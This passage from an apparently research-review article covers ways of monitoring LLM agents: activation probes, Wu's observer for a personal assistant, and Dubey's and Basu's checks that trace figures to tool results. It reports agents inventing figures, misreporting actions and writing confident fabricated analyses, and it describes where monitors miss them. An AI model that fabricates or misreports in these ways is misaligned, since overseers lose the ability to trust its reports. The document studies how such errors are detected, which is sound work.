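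Much of the signal came from the search results, because runs that retrieve similar passages also have similar activations. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted consistency better than the activations did (a correlation of −0.63). Once Mehta and Datta accounted for text similarity, the activations added nothing detectable to the prediction. A runtime can calculate text similarity from the logs without access to the model's internals. The link between activations and consistency also disappeared on the harder half of the questions.

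Mehta and Datta conclude that their measure detects stability but can't show that an agent settled too early. They also found that telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs 28% less variable than giving it an irrelevant instruction of the same length, but no more accurate.

### What the model believes and what is true

A probe reads what the model believes, which may be false. If a tool reports 42 litres of fuel when the tank holds 30, an accurate probe on an agent that trusts the tool will read 42. Detecting the error requires comparing the probe's reading with an independent observation, such as a new query to the database.

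Suppose an agent reports that it has saved a customer's record. The runtime can compare the report, the probe's reading and the database:

| Agent's report | Probe's reading | Database | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | Saved | Record present | None |
| Saved | Saved | Record missing | The agent's belief is wrong |
| Saved | Not saved | Record missing | The report contradicts the agent's belief |
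| Saved | Not saved | Record present | The probe or the agent's belief is wrong |

In the second and third rows, comparing the agent's report with the database would reveal the error without a probe. The probe helps to determine whether the agent has a wrong belief or is misreporting a correct one. An agent with a wrong belief needs the query result, while one that misreports a correct belief may already have it. A probe could help detect a wrong belief when the agent has said nothing about the record.

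Some researchers have tried to detect errors from activations alone, with limited success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes correctness as "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". In its tests, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over predictions based on the prompt. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to information from the output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06.

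One reason for the small gains may be that these probes partly detect which questions are difficult for any model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues) found that on standard tests, a model's own activations predicted its correctness no better than another model's did. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that the activations for one type of false answer largely overlapped with those for correct answers, so standard detectors failed to tell them apart. Like stated confidence, activations can't reflect a change that happens after the agent has read a record.

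The model's own decisions are a more promising target for probes because its activations produce them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes that read an agent's activations just before each step of a task to estimate whether the agent needs a tool and how risky the tool call would be.

The runtime still has to choose which beliefs to check against the environment. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, choosing them by features such as how much else depended on them worked better than checking at regular intervals on procedural tasks. Choosing the beliefs the agent was least sure of missed errors it was confident about. The confident guesses in the login test suggest that choosing beliefs by a probe's certainty would have a similar weakness.

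### Weights, labels and transfer

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used models with published weights because companies that sell access to closed models don't provide the activations. A customer who builds an agent on a closed model therefore couldn't attach probes to it, though the company that owns the model could.

Probes also need labelled examples. A few dozen were enough to estimate economic statistics in *Revealing economic facts* (2025), but an agent relies on many kinds of facts, and someone has to label examples for each kind. Feng and colleagues' probes also chose from fixed lists of 14 to 60 values, while an agent can create a file whose name is on no list.

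*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) comes closer to the comparison with a Bayesian filter. Ordinary language models were given sequences from simple random processes with hidden states, and linear probes recovered the probabilities that an exact filter would assign to those states. But each sequence had its own probe, trained on 1,000 positions where the correct probabilities were known. An engineer who could calculate those probabilities for a real task could run the filter instead of training a probe.

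A probe that works in one environment may fail in another. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for errors generalised only between tasks that require similar skills. Feng and colleagues' food probe identified the right foods in every template passage, but in only 85% of the stories and 58% of the Spanish translations. In the login test, part of the high accuracy in early layers came from memorising the phrasing of the simulated logs. Mehta and Datta also found the strongest signal at different layers in different models, so developers would probably have to repeat much of the work when they switch models.

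### Whether the decoded belief guides the action

Even an accurate reading of an agent's beliefs may not predict what it does next. In the grid world of *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, before the model began reasoning, probes detected with perfect accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open. After it had reasoned, their accuracy was about 89%. The high accuracy is unsurprising because the prompt contained both facts.

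The study then tested whether shifting the model's activations could change its choice of move. A shift in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a shift in a random direction. Adding a statement to the model's reasoning that another move was correct changed its preferred move in 63% to 100% of cases, depending on how settled the choice was. Other edits to the activations might work better, but the result shows that information a probe can read does not necessarily provide a way to change the model's behaviour.

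Sobotka and colleagues found a stronger link in games where a model plays repeatedly against an opponent with a fixed strategy. When they shifted the activations towards a different belief about the opponent, the model's play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In four of five comparisons across their games, probes estimated hidden facts more accurately than the models' own answers did.

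In about 95% of the repeated games, choosing the best move given the belief the probe decoded would have earned more than the model's own play. A developer could probably get most of this gain without a probe, using a program that counts the opponent's past moves. The opponent's strategy is close to the frequency of those moves, and a simple predictor that saw only the game's record estimated it almost as well as the probe.

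The decoded beliefs also responded less to new evidence as the games went on. The same evidence should shift a belief's log-odds by the same amount in every round. Llama 3.1 70B's shifts were about the right size at first but later became too small. By round 10, the correlation between the models' shifts and the correct ones was less than half its initial value. An agent with this weakness would be slowest to correct its beliefs late in a long task.

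*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping beliefs in an explicit record outside the model, along with the evidence for each change. A runtime could compare this record with the environment without access to the model's weights. Text in the prompt also seems to influence actions more than edits to activations do. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably, but their winnings did not consistently improve.

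## An automated observer in a production system

Most people who use an agent see only its output, not the activations that probes require, but reading that output can expose a wrong belief. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant that had run continuously on one Mac since March 2026. It carried out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as analysing notes overnight, and sent Wu the results through chat apps.

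Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the automated checks reported no problem. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, but a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that an analysis looked shallow or had never arrived.

The tests did badly partly because Wu collected only silent failures, which excludes any fault that a test caught. Wu adds that the system may have had an unusually attentive operator. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* also counts the incidents that monitors caught. In that 2025 study, people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services.

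### An error page that became an analysis

One of the assistant's nightly jobs looked for connections across about 290 notes. A first round of model calls extracted interesting signals, and a later call combined them into an analysis. One night, text copied from the web contained a malformed character that interrupted the program writing a request to the model. The request arrived incomplete, and the receiving program replied with error 400, the standard code for a faulty request.

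The job's logging function printed this error on the same channel as the job's results. The next program saved everything on that channel as signals, so the cache filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The last step gave these lines to a model and instructed it to find connections. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest.

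The original failure produced an explicit error, but it became hard to notice when the error message reached the model as data. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible". Wu added several safeguards afterwards but credits most of the repair to a three-character change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

A similar mix-up occurred when the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history. Thirty-six minutes later, Wu asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with invented instructions for changing the Mac's security settings.

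### Five text rules and a judge

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes an attempt to automate part of this reading. Once a day, a program checks the assistant's output against five rules based on past incidents. A rule fires if:

- error codes or other diagnostic messages appear in text meant for the user
- the text presents a claim from a blog or social media post as proven
- the text contains an exact phrase from an earlier fabrication
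- the text equates ideas from different fields without labelling the strength of the evidence
- the same filler appears at least three times, or headings have nothing under them

When a rule fires, a language model reads the document and judges, for example, whether the sources support its statements. The model has to quote its evidence. An ordinary program then searches the document for each quotation and discards any that doesn't appear word for word. If no quotation is left, the program changes the model's verdict to "clean".

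The system Wu calls an observer works more like a range test on a sensor reading than like an observer in the engineering sense. It doesn't estimate a state or predict the next output, so it has no residual. A person who notices that yesterday's analysis is missing is closer to an engineer's observer, because they expected an analysis and compared that expectation with what arrived.

The quotation rule prevents the judge from inventing evidence, but a real quotation may not support the verdict. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer medical questions and support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied real quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the rest were partly supported, and searching the same sources for better quotations raised the fully supported share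 to 85.1%. The model's main problem was therefore quoting too little, not making claims that the sources contradicted.

A judge that quotes its sources can also miss errors. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested whether judges detect when an AI-written memory would mislead a later reader, for example by turning hearsay into fact. The judge quoted the source for 89 of 90 items without being told to. On real output, it still missed 14 of the 20 misleading memories, often because it checked only whether the memory kept the main claim.

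Wu introduced the quotation rule after an early version of the observer falsely reported that a document was cut off. The observer had read only the first 2,000 characters, which ended mid-word. The rule alone might not have prevented this error, because the judge could have quoted the words before the cut, which do appear in the full document. The current version also marks any gap in a shortened document and tells the judge about it.

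### Old patterns and new ones

Wu tested the five rules, without the judge, on 14 documents. The rules caught all six fabrications based on known incidents and raised no false alarms on four clean documents. They missed all four fabrications of a new kind, such as an invented conference acceptance.

The six successes show that the rules work on the incidents they came from. Wu also confirmed that the detections depended on these rules by switching off the one responsible for each case, after which the fabrication went undetected. The result on the four clean documents is weaker evidence, because rules that flagged half of all clean documents would still flag none of the four about 6% of the time.

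Wu hopes that the judge will recognise new patterns, but with the normal settings it reads a document only after a rule has fired, so it would never read the invented conference acceptance. Sending the judge every document would remove this limitation but would require a model call for each one.

Wu first ran the observer in the background, where its verdicts could not affect the assistant's quality scores. On the first day, it raised a false alarm over star ratings that about ten sources repeated for good reason. Wu corrected the rule, and the observer then raised no alarms for 26 days. Wu had set the conditions for going live before looking at these results, and settled on the method of analysis before reading the live data.

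The observer gave no verdict in 12 days of live use, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is undefined. Wu had promised in advance not to present a quiet period as a success.

Twelve days without a report from the observer are weak evidence in any case. The earlier study recorded four fabrications in eight weeks. If fabrications had continued at random at that rate, a 12-day period would contain none about 42% of the time. By 5 October, however, the observer had reported nothing for another 56 live days, and at that rate the chance of no fabrications in all 68 days would be below 1%.

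Wu suggests that fabrications became rarer because of the safeguards added after the earlier incidents. But the observer also missed some fabrications. On 18 August, Wu noticed that a nightly analysis had invented a credibility grade and given a social media source too high a grade. None of the five rules covered this, so Wu added a sixth the same day.

### Failures that leave nothing to read

Wu also assessed whether a program that reads output could have detected each of 24 past incidents. It could have detected three fully and five partly. The other 16 left no evidence in the output. In one, nobody had added a finished job to the schedule, so it never ran.

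Even a better judge can't detect these failures from the content alone, but they can often be detected using a different source of information. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known monitor would have caught if someone had installed it. The unscheduled job belongs to the second group. Wu's system now compares the jobs that should run with those actually scheduled.

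Reading back a single bad note would have exposed another failure much sooner. For about five months, two jobs called a storage program with options it didn't support. The program discarded the content, saved the name of an option as the entire note, printed "recorded" and reported success. It created 327 such notes, which fed into weekly reviews and nightly analyses.

The extra source can also mislead. In the 60-day failure, macOS had blocked a backup to an external drive. The same block affected the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. An empty result can mean that there is nothing to find or that the tool had no permission to look. Wu's tools now report a permission refusal separately from an empty result.

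### Ten failures of the observer

The observer had ten silent failures of its own during development and the first weeks of live use.

| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| It couldn't find its list of jobs and scanned three disabled ones for five days while logging success | Wu followed up an outdated warning in its report |
| It reported a complete document as cut off | Wu checked the original |
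| Trial runs changed the production records | Code audit |
| Its own tests added invented failures to its score history for about two months | Check before going live |
| Its start-up program never loaded the setting that would make it live | Check before going live |
| On the first live day, its reports said that verdicts affected the scores, but they didn't | Code audit |
| When the judge was 90% confident that a document was clean, the report showed 90% confidence in the alarm | Code audit |
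| If it failed to save its report, it would still record "ok" | Code audit |
| It twice reported that a working filter for repeated links was failing | Wu questioned its reports |
| It didn't recognise some of the labels that jobs use for failure, so it could have recorded a disastrous day as normal | Code audit |

The observer didn't catch any of these failures during normal operation, although its own report provided the clue to the first. In late September, an audit found an eleventh failure, in which the observer read only the last section when a source produced several in a day.

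Other monitors in the system had similar faults. For months, 67 checks ran empty code, so they always passed. An alert meant to detect a complete loss of the language model searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert still passed its test because the test supplied the phrase.

Developers can find such faults by deliberately causing the problem a monitor should detect. Wu discovered the 67 empty checks this way, when a new check failed to go off. The method is the same as fault injection for agents. It matters most for monitors that are usually silent, because a broken one looks the same as a working one that has detected no problems.

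All this evidence comes from one system with one human operator, so the frequencies may be very different elsewhere. Wu built the observer, classified the incidents and wrote both papers with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and no independent person checked the classifications. The code and incident reports are public, so others can verify many of the counts.

### Tracing figures to tool results

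Wu's rules search finished text for signs of known fabrications. Dubey instead compares what an agent states with the tool results it received, which can expose an invented figure even if nobody has seen a similar one. One check requires every amount of money to match a tool result or be calculable from tool results.

Dubey also recalculated totals and looked for missing tool calls. These checks outperformed the statistical monitor, but Dubey designed them after studying failures in the same runs, so a later test with unchanged checks is more informative. In 120 new runs, recalculating totals caught 54% of failures. Adding the search for missing calls raised this to 93%, with no false alarms in 64 correct runs. With a different model, the checks caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in 10 correct runs.

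The agents invented an input without provocation in only 2 of 175 runs, so Dubey provoked fabrications. Recalculating the totals caught all 26 fabrications, but the tracing check alone caught only 6 of the 11 that involved an invented input.

Such a check can accept an invented number because arithmetic on the real ones happens to produce it. Suppose an agent has received ten different whole-dollar prices averaging $100. They can be added in 1,023 combinations, so an invented total of around $500 would probably match one of them. A stricter check would allow only the calculation the task requires.

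Dubey's third check tests whether a result has a form that its tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of runs with corrupted content, almost always within one step. A similar check could have stopped the false platform crisis, because an error message doesn't have the form of a list of signals. Tracing the numbers in that analysis would not have helped, since the code 400 was in the text the model received.

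*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to make the record of tool results harder to fake. After each call, the runtime creates a receipt with the number of results and the main facts, and signs it with a key the model can't access. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt shows three, a program flags the difference. Basu reports that in 1,800 artificial scenarios, the system caught 91% of inserted errors and flagged 4% of correct responses. The 91% figure is probably a little too high, because the detection rates for the six equally common types of error average 87%.

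A successful trace shows that the agent didn't invent the figure but, as Basu points out, it doesn't show that the tool was right. A matching number may also refer to the wrong thing, so *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) marks a number as verified only if it matches a stored claim that also specifies the subject, the time and the unit.

Suppose an agent reports that a ticket costs $500 when it now costs $700:

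| Cause of the error | Trace of the number | Trace of the number, ticket and date | New query to an independent, correct source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the price | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| The price belongs to another ticket | Passes | Alarm | Alarm |
| The tool returned the wrong price | Passes | Passes | Alarm |
| The price rose after the agent read it | Passes | Passes | Alarm |

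The new query helps only if its source is correct. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models that judged whether an answer cited a rule still in force. When a register wrongly listed current rules as replaced, one model rejected all nine correct answers, compared with six without a register. Another rejected eight with the register and four without it. The nine answers covered only three rules, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

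Basu's receipts record the time of each call, so a runtime can at least calculate how old a result is. If the result is older than a set limit, the runtime could repeat the query before an important action. The limit would be seconds for a share price but perhaps months for a postal address.
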